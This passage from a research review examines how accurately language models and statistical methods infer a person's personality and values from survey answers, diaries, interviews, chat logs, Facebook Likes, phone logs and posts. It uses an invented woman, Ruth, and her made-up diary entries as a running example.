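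The first three waves contained 500 questions:

| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| Personality tests | 279 |
| Cognitive ability | 85 |
| Classic experiments on judgement and choice | 48 |
| Whether to buy a product at a given price | 40 |
| Economic preferences, such as patience and risk | 34 |
| Demographics | 14 |

Repeating the classic experiments and the pricing questions in the fourth wave gave the test-retest consistency of 81.7%. Schwartz's questionnaire isn't among the tests. The closest tests to it are 24 questions on whether people care more about getting ahead or getting along, 16 on individualism and collectivism, and six on the environment. So the dataset is a better test of what personality and ability records reveal than of what a full value questionnaire would reveal.

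The twins that reached 71.7% ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Toubia and colleagues also tried other models, shorter summaries, step-by-step reasoning and some extra training, which all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

Some of the errors were on morally loaded questions, and those errors were all in the same direction. In one question, people imagined a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but carries a 5% chance of death. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. About 45% of people also supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them. An AI that made the same kind of error about Ruth would attribute the language model's typical opinions to her.

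### The Columbia experiments

The questions that Toubia and colleagues held out came from well-known studies, and a language model's training data may have included descriptions of them. Peng and colleagues, based mainly at Columbia University, ran a harder test with 19 new studies, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. They preregistered the studies, fixing the questions and main measures before collecting data. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of the Twin-2K-500 participants took part in at least one study. The 164 outcomes covered topics such as privacy, hiring algorithms, luxury goods, taxes and sharing news. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given the person's full set of earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text.

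The twins' accuracy was about 0.75, and chance could easily explain the small difference between them and twins built from demographics alone. The full records did bring a small but real improvement in the average correlation, to 0.197, and the correlation was above zero for 157 of the 164 outcomes. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.197 means the twins put two people who differ in the right order about 56% of the time.

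The twins also did much better on some questions than the average suggests. On the question about lack of control, the full records raised the correlation to 0.555 but hardly changed the accuracy. Twins built from those records put about 69% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 53% for twins built from demographics alone.

### Answers that are too uniform

For 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's. Peng and colleagues treat this as a fault and propose the spread of human answers as a benchmark for better twins. That is the right benchmark when twins stand in for a population, since a simulated survey with nobody at the extremes would mislead, but it is less suitable for predicting one person. When predictions correlate with answers at 0.2, the predictions with the smallest squared error vary a fifth as much as the answers do, because guesses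 based on such weak information should stay near the average. If Ruth's twin gave more extreme answers without better information about her, it would be badly wrong more often.

The more serious problem is where the answers cluster. Peng and colleagues rescaled all answers from 0 to 1 and measured how far the full-record twins' answers were from three comparison points.

| Full-record twins compared with | Average distance |
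|---|---|
| Twins built from demographics alone | 0.132 |
| The same model with no information about the person | 0.175 |
| The actual people | 0.252 |

Ruth's twin would on average answer more like a generic woman of her age, income and politics than like Ruth. The news release on the study, carried in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, describes this as answering as an average "woman" rather than an individual woman. The comparison makes the twins look a little worse than they are, because people's own answers also vary. In the original Twin-2K-500 retest, people's two sets of answers were about 0.18 apart. The retest used different questions, so this is only a rough guide, but part of the 0.252 is probably noise that no twin could predict.

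### Who is predicted worse, and on what

The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance than for people with little schooling, low incomes or strong political views. This is a problem for inferring values because people with unusual convictions are among those the twins predict less well, and they have the most to lose from an AI that assumes ordinary ones.

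Correlations were also higher for questions about personality, conflict and helping others than for political questions and questions with a socially desirable answer. Many questions about values are political or have a socially desirable answer.

Several of the twins' errors again went in a consistent direction. Their answers showed more trust in others, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the answers of the people they imitated. In a study of online fees, the twins' answers overstated how much liberal participants wanted regulation. They also understated how much people used Netflix and TikTok, so a twin of Ruth might lead an AI to think she uses them less than she does.

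The twins' answers to factual questions were also nearly perfect, unlike people's, and they sometimes reproduced published findings instead of the participants' behaviour. In a classic scenario about organ donation, the default option strongly influenced the twins, as the literature would predict, but not the actual participants. In a less familiar scenario about green energy, only the participants followed the default. A twin that does well on famous questions may therefore be reproducing the literature, which doesn't help with a new decision about Ruth.

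### Newer models and an existing panel

Peng and colleagues repeated the test with other models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did significantly better than GPT-4.1. Removing the randomness from GPT-4.1's answers raised the correlation slightly, to 0.232. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on millions of choices from psychology experiments, did worse.

Zhang and Ma repeated the Twin-2K-500 test with six models, including the newer Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, similar to GPT-4.1-mini's earlier result. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers could produce. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known effects in human judgement, compared with 5 to 7 for the other models, but two older DeepSeek models had the highest accuracy for individuals.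 A model can evidently get better at imitating people's common errors without getting better at predicting a particular person's answers.

None of these repeats used the strongest models of late 2026. Park and colleagues' simulations, which combine surveys with interviews, improved a good deal when Claude Opus 5.5 replaced GPT-4o, so the Columbia figures may be out of date for the best current models. It is still unclear how much better those models would do with questionnaires alone.

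Zhang and Ma also built twins from COVID-Dynamic, a panel that had surveyed the same people repeatedly during the pandemic. Most models scored between 0.75 and 0.80. Telling a model the date or what was happening at the time made almost no difference; DeepSeek V4-Flash, for instance, stayed between 0.765 and 0.770. This matters less for values, which are meant to last, than for preferences. If Ruth's feelings about hospitals changed after an operation, adding the date to her old answers would probably not be enough for her twin to reflect the change.

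The relevance of the questions mattered more than their number. Zhang and Ma had the models predict people's answers to Big Five questions from their other answers. The models did nearly as well with a subset chosen for its relevance to the Big Five as with the full set, and occasionally better. They did clearly worse with demographics alone.

A twin's score on a personality test means the same as a person's only if each question reflects its trait to the same degree in both sets of answers. No comparison in the Twin-2K-500 data met this condition, so a 4 for conscientiousness from Ruth's twin doesn't mean quite the same as a 4 from Ruth. More than half of the questions differed, often because they were tied more closely to the trait in the twins' answers.

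### The case for the twins

The low correlations could mean that language models make poor use of the records, or that the records contain little about the outcomes. To distinguish these explanations, Peng and colleagues compared the twins with XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost received the same records, but it also had to be trained on other participants' answers to the question it was predicting.

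With full records, XGBoost needed about 180 people's answers to a question to match the correlation of the twins, which were given none. It needed only about 75 to match their accuracy. The twins' advantage matters because most decisions an AI makes for Ruth, such as whether to move her check-up to fit in a meeting, will never come with 180 other people's answers to the same question. A conventional model can't be trained for such a decision, but a language model can guess somewhat better than chance.

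Even when trained on 650 people's answers, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29. A better method might extract more, but 500 answers about personality, ability and money seem to contain only modest information about how someone will respond to a new study on privacy or luxury goods. Peng and colleagues suggest that psychologists may need new measures.

### Predicting a person's other values

Records should be more informative when both they and the questions being predicted are about values. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, using the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as family, religion, trust, politics and science. They rewrote the answers of about 93,000 people as statements, such as "family is important in my life". A model read up to 200 of one person's statements, then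 had to choose the statement that matched that person's answer to each of 39 other questions. In the easier version of the test, most questions had two opposing statements, while the harder version also distinguished degrees, such as "very" and "somewhat" satisfied.

| Method | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
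| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Majority vote of the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on other respondents' answers | 74.7% | 60.6% |

In the easier version, the 200 answers helped GPT-4o somewhat, but it still did worse than picking the most common answer to each question. In the harder version, it did worse with the 200 answers than with demographics alone. A simple method that took the majority vote of the respondents who shared the most answers with the person did much better.

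The limit here is different from the one in the Columbia data, because the answers contain a good deal of information about the person's other values that GPT-4o failed to extract. Similar respondents may predict those values well partly because they live in the same country, and to that extent the method is close to a demographic guess. Like XGBoost, both the vote and the trained model rely on other people's answers to the same questions.

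Xu and colleagues' VISTA, released in October 2026, uses only American and British respondents, which removes most of the differences between countries. A small value model turns about 130 of a person's answers into 32 numbers and predicts their other answers from those. A second network uses the same 32 numbers to adjust the internal calculations of a language model, Llama-3-8B, so that its answers shift towards the person's.

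The value model alone correctly predicted 78.9% of the held-out answers, compared with 72.7% without information about the person and 70.2% with another person's numbers. On the questions where people disagreed most, information about the person raised accuracy from 58.7% to 71.1%. This is some of the clearest evidence in this area that questionnaires reveal an individual's values, because the gain is largest where guessing the common answer is least accurate.

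Much of the gain disappeared when the numbers were used to adjust the language model, Llama-3-8B. The adjusted model reached 64.9% with the person's own numbers and 63.3% with the average person's. Putting all of the person's answers into the prompt gave 62.3%. An AI could therefore have a fairly good profile of Ruth and still barely use it. Llama-3-8B is old and small, and a stronger model might lose less of the gain.

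The profile needs few questions. VISTA can choose each question by how much its answer should help predict the rest, and stop when more questions would add little. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after about 8 of 131 questions, with 94% of the improvement from asking them all. Jiang and colleagues also found diminishing returns without choosing the questions this way. GPT-4o reached 60.6% with 50 answers and 63.5% with 200. Ruth would not need to spend 2.4 hours on questionnaires, though eight questions can't reveal anything that the longer survey wouldn't.

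Xu and colleagues also had Llama-3-8B write texts expressing people's opinions. This time the records were 18 answers, from a separate American survey, about whether the world is safe, meaningful and so on. When the prompt included those answers, the model repeated them in 78% of its texts, whether or not they were relevant. One participant thought that retirement income was not the federal government's responsibility. The prompted model argued on this person's behalf for a more active government role, and added a remark about what is meant to happen in life. VISTA's text agreed with the participant. But across all participants, information about the person made VISTA's texts match their survey answers only 1.2 percentage points more often.

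Every method that Xu and colleagues tried was poor at predicting minority views. In the World Values Survey test, where nearly all the questions had just two options, 27% of the answers differed from the most common one. The adjusted model got 41% of these right, and prompting with the person's answers got 16%. If Ruth would rather have her evenings than the extra years, and most people like her would choose the years, an AI that relied on either method would probably predict her choice incorrectly.

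## Diaries, interviews and conversations

In a diary, an interview or a long conversation, people explain why they did something, what they wish they had done instead, what they feel torn between and what they plan to do. A questionnaire can record that Ruth would rather have her evenings than the extra years, but not her reasons. A regret is evidence of which acts the person considers mistakes. A conflict shows that the person held two values even though they acted on only one, while a log of their actions would show only the value they acted on.

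Using such text as evidence assumes that people write about what matters to them and mean what they write, but mood, audience and purpose can all make that false. A person will describe the same job differently after a good day and a bad one. They would probably give their manager and their sister different accounts of a missed check-up, and may imagine a reader even when writing a private diary. Someone who starts a diary to get through a divorce will write mostly about the divorce.

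People also leave things out of their diaries. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people to record a one-minute video about the day's most significant event, and to rate their own behaviour on an 81-item questionnaire, every day for about two weeks. Language models scored the video transcripts for several kinds of psychological problem, including antagonism, such as acting aggressively towards someone. People whom the models scored as antagonistic were more agreeable and less narcissistic than people who rated themselves as antagonistic. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people seldom bring up their worst behaviour unprompted but will admit to it when asked. For the same reason, an AI reading someone's diary could easily miss that they value power.

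### Reading a diary entry

A language model asked for Ruth's values can write a fluent summary that mixes up what she did, what she felt and what she now thinks about it. A slower procedure keeps these apart:

1. Sort the statements into stated aims, reported acts, feelings at the time and later judgements.
2. For each inferred value, list the dated passages that support it and any that count against it.
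3. Write down a rival reading of each passage that a reasonable person could hold.
4. If the diary never mentions a value, record it as unknown, not as unimportant.

Here are two invented entries from Ruth's diary.

> *Tuesday 10 March.* Up till half past one with the series again. It was lovely to have the house quiet for once. Wish I hadn't, I was useless at work today. Moved the check-up to April because of the budget meeting. I must start looking after myself.
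>
> *Saturday 21 March.* Three good nights' sleep. I don't think I mind the late nights as much as I said. They're the only hours that are mine. I do mind putting off the check-up.

| Date | Passage | Kind | What it may show | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Up till half past one | Act | She values pleasure | Habit |
| 10 March | Lovely, the house quiet | Feeling | She values pleasure | She values time to herself, and the series hardly matters |
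| 10 March | Wish I hadn't | Later judgement, when tired | She values health | She minds the bad day at work, not the lost sleep |
| 10 March | Moved the check-up | Act | Work comes before health | The check-up could move and the meeting couldn't |
| 10 March | I must start looking after myself | Aim | She values health | It is what people write after a bad night |
| 21 March | The only hours that are mine | Later judgement, when rested | She values independence | She is excusing a habit she can't break |
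| 21 March | The check-up I do mind | Later judgement, when rested | She values health | One symptom is worrying her |

The check-up is the easier case because Ruth says, when she is rested, that she minds having moved it. An AI deciding whether to move it again should probably leave it alone, even though moving it looks like putting work above health.

The late nights are harder to interpret, because Ruth regrets one on 10 March and takes most of the regret back eleven days later. If her rested judgement counts for more, which is a normative assumption, then she may stay up mainly to have time to herself. She could get that from a quiet evening that ended at eleven. But the two entries would fit about equally well if she were making excuses. More regrets written on tired mornings would add little, since tiredness would distort them all in the same way. An entry about a quiet evening without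 television would be more useful.

### Personality from video diaries and streams of thought

Most tests of what language models can infer from first-person text are about personality traits. The most encouraging of them, *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour*), used text from recordings of people saying whatever came into their heads and from video diaries by the sample that Ringwald and colleagues later used. "Zero-shot" means that the models received instructions but no examples to learn from.

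Seven commercial models scored the Big Five traits of more than 160 people in total. Their scores agreed with people's self-ratings at least as well as ratings by friends and relatives typically do, and the average of all seven models' scores agreed best. The scores also predicted people's daily emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had received a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment.

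In later results from Ringwald and colleagues, the models' scores for psychological problems correlated with self-reports at 0.42 on average across people. This is close to the 0.43 to 0.45 that earlier research had found between people's self-reports and reports by those who know them. Each participant had supplied only about 1,800 words. The scores also tracked each person's day-to-day changes, with an average correlation of 0.28. A single entry therefore reflects the day as well as the person, and an AI looking for lasting values has to separate the two.

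The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a news release on the *Nature Human Behaviour* study, suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. But according to the release, the study did not test the models against friends or family. The comparison uses levels of agreement from other research.

### Why the interview results were weaker

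Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, had more text per person and got much worse results. They analysed interviews with the 518 of 555 American adults who had complete personality scores. The interviews averaged nearly 3,000 words and covered recent emotional and social experiences. Four language models predicted people's answers to a ten-question personality test. The highest correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.27, for the question about being lazy, and the highest for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. Every model's predictions correlated negatively with people's answers about being outgoing. GPT-4.1 mini gave nearly the same trait scores when the researchers repeated the test, so consistent predictions are not necessarily accurate.

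The 0.25 is low partly because the questionnaire used only two questions per trait, and the reliability of those scores ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. But correcting for that noise raises the figure only to 0.30.

The researchers had also stripped punctuation and common words from the transcripts. The standard list they used includes "not", so "I did not enjoy it" could have reached the models as "enjoy". This was not the main problem either. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini the same interviews in conversational form, with the interviewer's questions left in, and no trait correlation exceeded 0.16.

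Differences between the models and prompts may matter more. The interview studies scored each model separately, and several of the models were small. Ringwald and colleagues averaged the results from six models, including the full-sized GPT-5, and prompted them to respond as if they were the participant, whereas GPT-5 mini was prompted to act as a psychologically insightful judge. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped little in the interview studies. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better with the same text.

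Topic and timing probably matter too. The interviews took place in a single session, and many of the questions were about stressful events, such as a firefighter's most frightening call. One participant described a week full of recruitment events and evenings with friends, and a model scored this person 4.5 out of 5 for extraversion, while the participant's own score was 2.0. With fifteen diaries recorded on different days, a model is less likely to mistake a busy week for a sociable character. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

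The interviews did contain information that the prompted models missed. In the 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on the interviews and scores of 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlation reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but it stayed slightly below zero for openness. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also reports that agreement with self-ratings was lowest for zero-shot models and rose as researchers customized the model.

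The 0.72 may overstate the method's accuracy, however. It comes from about 104 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.80. The sample also combined firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injuries or trauma, students and other adults, whose interviews included different questions. A trained model could identify the group from the text and predict the group's average score without learning anything about the individual. Consistent with this, a simpler method reached 0.58 for conscientiousness after training on only 82 people but did worse with 414, though Zhu and colleagues suggest that untuned settings may partly explain this. Correlations within each group would show how much the model had learned about individuals.

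*Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* (Hussain, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids two of these problems, the single week and the short questionnaire. It used interviews in which 1,408 people aged 55 to 64 told the story of their lives since age 18 in four chapters, along with a 240-question personality test that they completed. The model processes each story in overlapping pieces and gives more weight to the pieces that help most in predicting a trait, so a reader can check which passages the score relied on. Hindsight distorts life stories, however, because a person of 60 chooses events that make sense of how their life turned out.

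Even a perfectly accurate conscientiousness score would not show why Ruth works long hours. Her diary might give the reason, but a method that reduces the diary to five trait scores discards that reason.

### Values from a month of casual chat

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested directly whether a language model could infer people's values from conversation. Twenty people chatted for several weeks with Day, a chatbot instructed to behave like a curious friend and given no instructions about values. They sent an average of 159 messages each, about anything from rodeos to guilt over a PhD. They also completed the 57-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which covers his 19 narrower values. A language model predicted their answers from the chats.

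The model matched 30% of the answers exactly and came within one point on 64%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because two random answers on a six-point scale are within one point of each other 44% of the time. Across the values, the predicted and actual scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58. Some of that correlation may reflect priorities most people share, such as caring more about friends than power.

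The results for single values are more informative. The table shows agreement beyond chance as a weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match.

| Value | Within one point | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Hedonism | 65% | 0.33 |
| Personal security | 59% | 0.31 |
| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
| Power through wealth | 49% | 0.11 |
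| Security of society | 54% | 0.08 |
| Independence of thought | 75% | 0.01 |

The model's estimates of independence of thought were usually close, but they were no better than chance at telling one participant from another. Agreement was modest for hedonism and personal security, the two values most relevant to Ruth's late nights. All of these figures are rough because they come from only 20 people.

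Some of the errors came from treating silence on a subject as evidence. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model predicted 2 because the subject had never come up. In another case, the model predicted a low rating for valuing wealth, citing a cheap kebab the participant had eaten for lunch. Other errors came from treating feelings as values. The model predicted 6 for how much a woman wanted to avoid being shamed by others after she wrote that she was "embarrassed to exist", but she had rated this 3 and said she didn't much care what people thought of her. The model might have avoided this error by classifying her remark as a feeling and writing down another possible interpretation.

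Yun and colleagues also showed participants two unlabelled charts, one based on their questionnaire answers and one the AI had made from the chats, and asked which represented their values better. Fifteen chose the questionnaire chart and five chose the AI's. One of the five realized she had misread some questions, and another said she habitually picked answers near the middle. A mismatch with a questionnaire is therefore not always the AI's mistake.

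Participants' approval is also hard to interpret. They rated how much AI-written answers sounded like them. Answers based on their chats scored 77% of the maximum, slightly above the 73% for answers based on their questionnaires. But "sounds like me" covers style as well as opinion, and a chat log contains a person's style. Answers based on random values still scored 51%, partly because some were pleasant and general, and people readily accept generic descriptions of themselves.

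Explanations could also change people's minds. When the man who had rated his country's security 5 read the model's reasoning, he decided that the model was right and that he just didn't think about the subject. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the argument was fluent. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values, which is better evidence that the system was convincing than that it was accurate.

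### Different values for different people

*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) studied messages that people had already sent to friends, relatives and colleagues, rather than conversations with a single new audience like Day. Eighteen participants supplied 79 chat logs. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, rated how strongly each conversation expressed each of Schwartz's ten values, from 1 to 5. If a conversation contained no evidence about a value, the model had to answer "no data". In pilot tests without that option, models gave low ratings to values that nobody had discussed, the same error that Yun and colleagues found.

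The system then averages the ratings for each relationship, using this weight for each conversation:

weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight ÷ 100) × confidence ÷ 100

Insight is the model's estimate, from 0 to 100, of how much the conversation reveals about values in general, and confidence is how clearly the conversation expresses the value in question. A long talk about a career change, with an insight of 90 and a confidence of 80, gets a weight of 0.74. A quick exchange about lunch, with scores of 10 and 30, gets 0.08. The same weighting would suit a diary, where most entries reveal little about any value.

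The resulting profiles differed between relationships. A simple classifier using only a new conversation's value ratings matched the conversation to the right relationship 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance. Before seeing any results, participants said whether they showed more of a given value to one person or group than to another. When they had an opinion, they agreed with the system 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Koo and colleagues asked mainly about the largest differences the system had found, so agreement on smaller ones is probably lower.

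Some of the differences came from the subject or the person's role. One participant's messages expressed achievement strongly in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible. Another participant expressed power more strongly in a project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. Each person could have the same priorities in every group and still produce these profiles.

The model also misread jokes, and it took threatening religious language from a running joke about *The Exorcist* literally. One participant thought his friendship would be better with less benevolence, because he and his friend showed affection by teasing and became polite when they were distant. Several participants said they saved important conversations for calls or meetings, which don't appear in chat logs.

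For these reasons, Koo and colleagues do not treat the values someone expresses in a relationship as an estimate of the values they hold. One participant said he cared far more about achievement than his messages suggested. Another suggested that the values that varied between her relationships described how she treats different people, while the values that stayed the same described her. An AI could sensibly start from that reading, but a value can also stay the same because the person keeps up the same pretence with everyone. If Ruth writes about deadlines to her sister and hardly mentions them to her friends, the messages are weak evidence that work comes first for her, but they might explain why her sister thinks it does.

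## Likes, posts and phone data

Few people keep a diary or sit through a two-hour interview, but most leave digital records, such as the Facebook pages they like, the posts they write and the times they use their phones. Researchers have mostly used these records to predict personality traits, and far fewer have tried to predict values. An AI with only these records may therefore have to infer someone's personality traits first and then guess their values from those.

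### A prediction about people with similar traces

Researchers first collect likes, posts or phone data from many people, along with their questionnaire scores, and fit a model that predicts the scores from the data. They can then use the model to estimate scores from the data of someone who never filled in the questionnaire.

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, did this with 58,466 American volunteers who used a Facebook app called myPersonality. They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered 1 if the person had liked the page and 0 if not. A standard technique, singular-value decomposition, compressed the columns into 100 components, each of which is roughly a pattern of Likes that tend to occur together. A regression then gave each component a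 weight:

predicted score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Each C measures how strongly one person's Likes fit a pattern, and each β is the weight given to that pattern, estimated from other people's scores. Kosinski and colleagues always tested the model on people whose data they had not used to fit it.

Nothing in the formula explains why a Like goes with a trait. The best predictors of high intelligence included "Thunderstorms", "Science" and "Curly Fries". People who liked Hello Kitty tended to be high in openness and low in conscientiousness. If Ruth liked Hello Kitty only to please a niece, the model would still lower its estimate of her conscientiousness, because its prediction is roughly the average score of people with similar Likes.

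Individuals vary widely around that average. Suppose that Likes correlate with conscientiousness at 0.4, that both follow a bell curve, and that Ruth's Likes are one standard deviation from the average, towards the conscientious end. The best guess is that she is 0.4 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. That guess would typically be off by √(1 − 0.4²), or 0.92 standard deviations, compared with 1 for a guess made knowing nothing about her. About a third of people with the same Likes would be less conscientious than average.

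### Likes

In the 2013 study, predictions from Likes correlated with people's test scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and between 0.17 and 0.30 for the other three traits and satisfaction with life. When people retook the openness test, their two scores correlated at only 0.50, so Kosinski and colleagues conclude that Likes are roughly as informative about openness as the test score is. Correcting for noise in the test supports this fairly well, since Likes then correlate at about 0.61 with the steady part of a person's openness, compared with about 0.71 for a single test score. But the test had only 20 questions for all five traits, which made its accuracy easier to match. For the other traits, the correlations for Likes were about half the retest correlations.

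The model did better on politics, which is closer to values than most traits are. Given one Democrat and one Republican, it correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. This is easier than labelling one person alone. Party is also a crude guide to values, since two people can vote the same way for different reasons.

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared personality predictions from Facebook Likes with the judgements of people's Facebook friends. The sample was 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-question personality test. The computer's predictions correlated with people's own scores at 0.56. Friends' judgements, taken from a questionnaire they filled in about the person, correlated at 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, the computer would rank two people correctly on a trait about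 69% of the time, and a friend would do so about 66% of the time.

The computer needed 10 Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a spouse, according to *Facebook's Infection*, a University of Cambridge news page about the study. The average Facebook user has about 227 Likes, according to the page, but heavy users raise the average. In the 2013 sample, the mean was 170 and the median was 68, so the computer would have had too few Likes to beat a friend for half of those users.

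The comparison also favours the computer because the model was trained on thousands of people's Likes and self-ratings, then tested on predicting more self-ratings. A friend who sees something in Ruth that she doesn't see in herself would be scored as less accurate. Still, Youyou and colleagues found that the computer's judgements were also better than friends' at predicting outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. They predicted some outcomes better than people's own ratings did, so the model had evidently learned more than how people rate themselves.

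### Phones

Likes are partly a public display, but a phone also records things that few people do for an audience, such as when they pick it up in the morning. Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020) logged 25 million events on the phones of 624 volunteers over 30 days for *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*. They turned the logs into thousands of variables covering calls and messages, music, apps, movement, overall phone use and activity by day and night.

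The abstract gives correlations of 0.37 for broad traits and 0.40 for narrower ones, the same as the figures for extraversion and sociableness, the best-predicted trait of each kind. The correlation was 0.31 for conscientiousness and 0.29 for openness. For agreeableness it was 0.05, and the predictions were no better than guessing the average. This is a problem for anyone interested in values, because a month of phone logs revealed almost nothing about how considerate a person is.

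Some of the useful clues were very specific. People who put their phones down earlier at night and picked them up earlier in the morning tended to be more conscientious, as did people who used weather apps and timers. The model also predicted a greater love of order for people who usually unplugged their phones with more than 60% charge. Stachl and colleagues warn against applying single clues outside their sample. A nurse on night shifts would look careless if judged by the timing of phone use, and so would Ruth, whose phone is presumably beside her on the sofa after midnight.

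### Language models reading posts

The models so far had to learn from thousands of people's questionnaires. A general language model can estimate someone's personality traits from their posts without that training. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (2024), Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 Facebook status updates of 1,000 adults, 20 at a time, and asked for Big Five ratings. The average correlation with people's own scores was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. Much of this accuracy came from the first 20 updates.

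These figures are close to what trained models achieve. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites two meta-analyses of research on social media traces. Azucar and colleagues found correlations from 0.29 to 0.40, and Marengo and Montag found an average of about 0.3.

| Trait | Phone logs, Stachl and colleagues | Posts read by GPT-4, Peters and Matz | Social media traces, Azucar's meta-analysis |
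|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Extraversion | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Agreeableness | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Neuroticism | Not reliable | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Both GPT models rated people as less agreeable, less conscientious and more neurotic than they rated themselves. They also rated women as more conscientious than men, a difference that did not appear in the self-ratings. For 68 people, Peters and Matz also had ratings from Facebook friends, based on only ten questions. The friends' ratings correlated with self-ratings at 0.30 on average, about the same as GPT-4's, but a sample of 68 is too small to tell which is better.

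A more recent study is less encouraging. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four language models read the posts of 125 Facebook users and answer a 60-question personality test as each user would, then repeat the test without the posts. The posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate. They cut Llama's average error on agreeableness from 1.33 points to 0.68 on a five-point scale. But on openness, GPT-4's error was 0.50 with the posts and 0.58 without them, while Llama and another small model, Gemma, reached 0.47 with no posts at all. Giving the models more text did not reliably reduce the error either.

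The results were worst for people with unusual scores. GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Users in this sample scored high on openness, with a median of 4.25 out of 5, so a model that rates everybody as open will look accurate on average even though it is badly wrong about the least open users.

Both studies can be right, because Peters and Matz measured correlation and Di Cursi and colleagues measured error. A correlation of 0.31 reduces the average error by only about 5% compared with guessing the average for everyone, even if the predictions have exactly the right average and spread, and GPT-4's did not. Di Cursi and colleagues left out correlations, arguing that they can look low when errors are small. That is true, but without them it is hard to know whether the posts helped the models rank people.

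In a further test, Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models each person's actual trait scores instead of the posts. Only GPT-4 turned the scores into convincing answers. The other three models therefore had trouble answering in character even when they didn't have to infer the person's traits. Those three were small, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

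### Values in people's own words

In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) tried to infer people's values directly from text, without first inferring their personality traits. They asked 767 people to write for at least six minutes about the values that guided their lives, and for another six about what they had done in the past week. The same people also rated the importance of 57 values on an older questionnaire by Schwartz. Software sorted words that tended to occur together, such as "honest", "trust" and "lie", into 16 value themes and 27 themes of everyday activity. It also counted how often each person used the words in each theme.

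The themes in people's essays correlated only weakly with their values on the questionnaire. People who wrote about God and church scored higher on tradition, but only about 30 of the 160 pairs of a theme and a value had a correlation of 0.1 or more.

Boyd and colleagues conclude that the words are the better measure, because the value themes were linked to 14 of the 27 activity themes and the questionnaire to only 6. This comparison somewhat favors the words, because someone who likes to write about church will probably do so in both the values essay and the activities essay, whether or not religion guides their decisions.

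Counting words is also a crude way to read an essay. One participant's essay scored more than four times the average for work, based on four of its 84 words, apparently "work", "hard" and two uses of "best", one of them in "hoping for the best". Boyd and colleagues say that this person's questionnaire showed no particularly strong values, but the person scored 1.72 points below their own average on power and 0.88 above it on self-direction, which seems fairly definite.

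The link was even weaker in ordinary posts. Boyd and colleagues had the Facebook updates of 130,828 people, of whom 1,260 had completed the values questionnaire. Only 14 of the 160 pairs reached a correlation of 0.1, and none reached 0.2. People writing updates are mostly not trying to describe their values. A modern language model would read the updates far better than a word count does, but it could not recover values that never influenced what someone posted.

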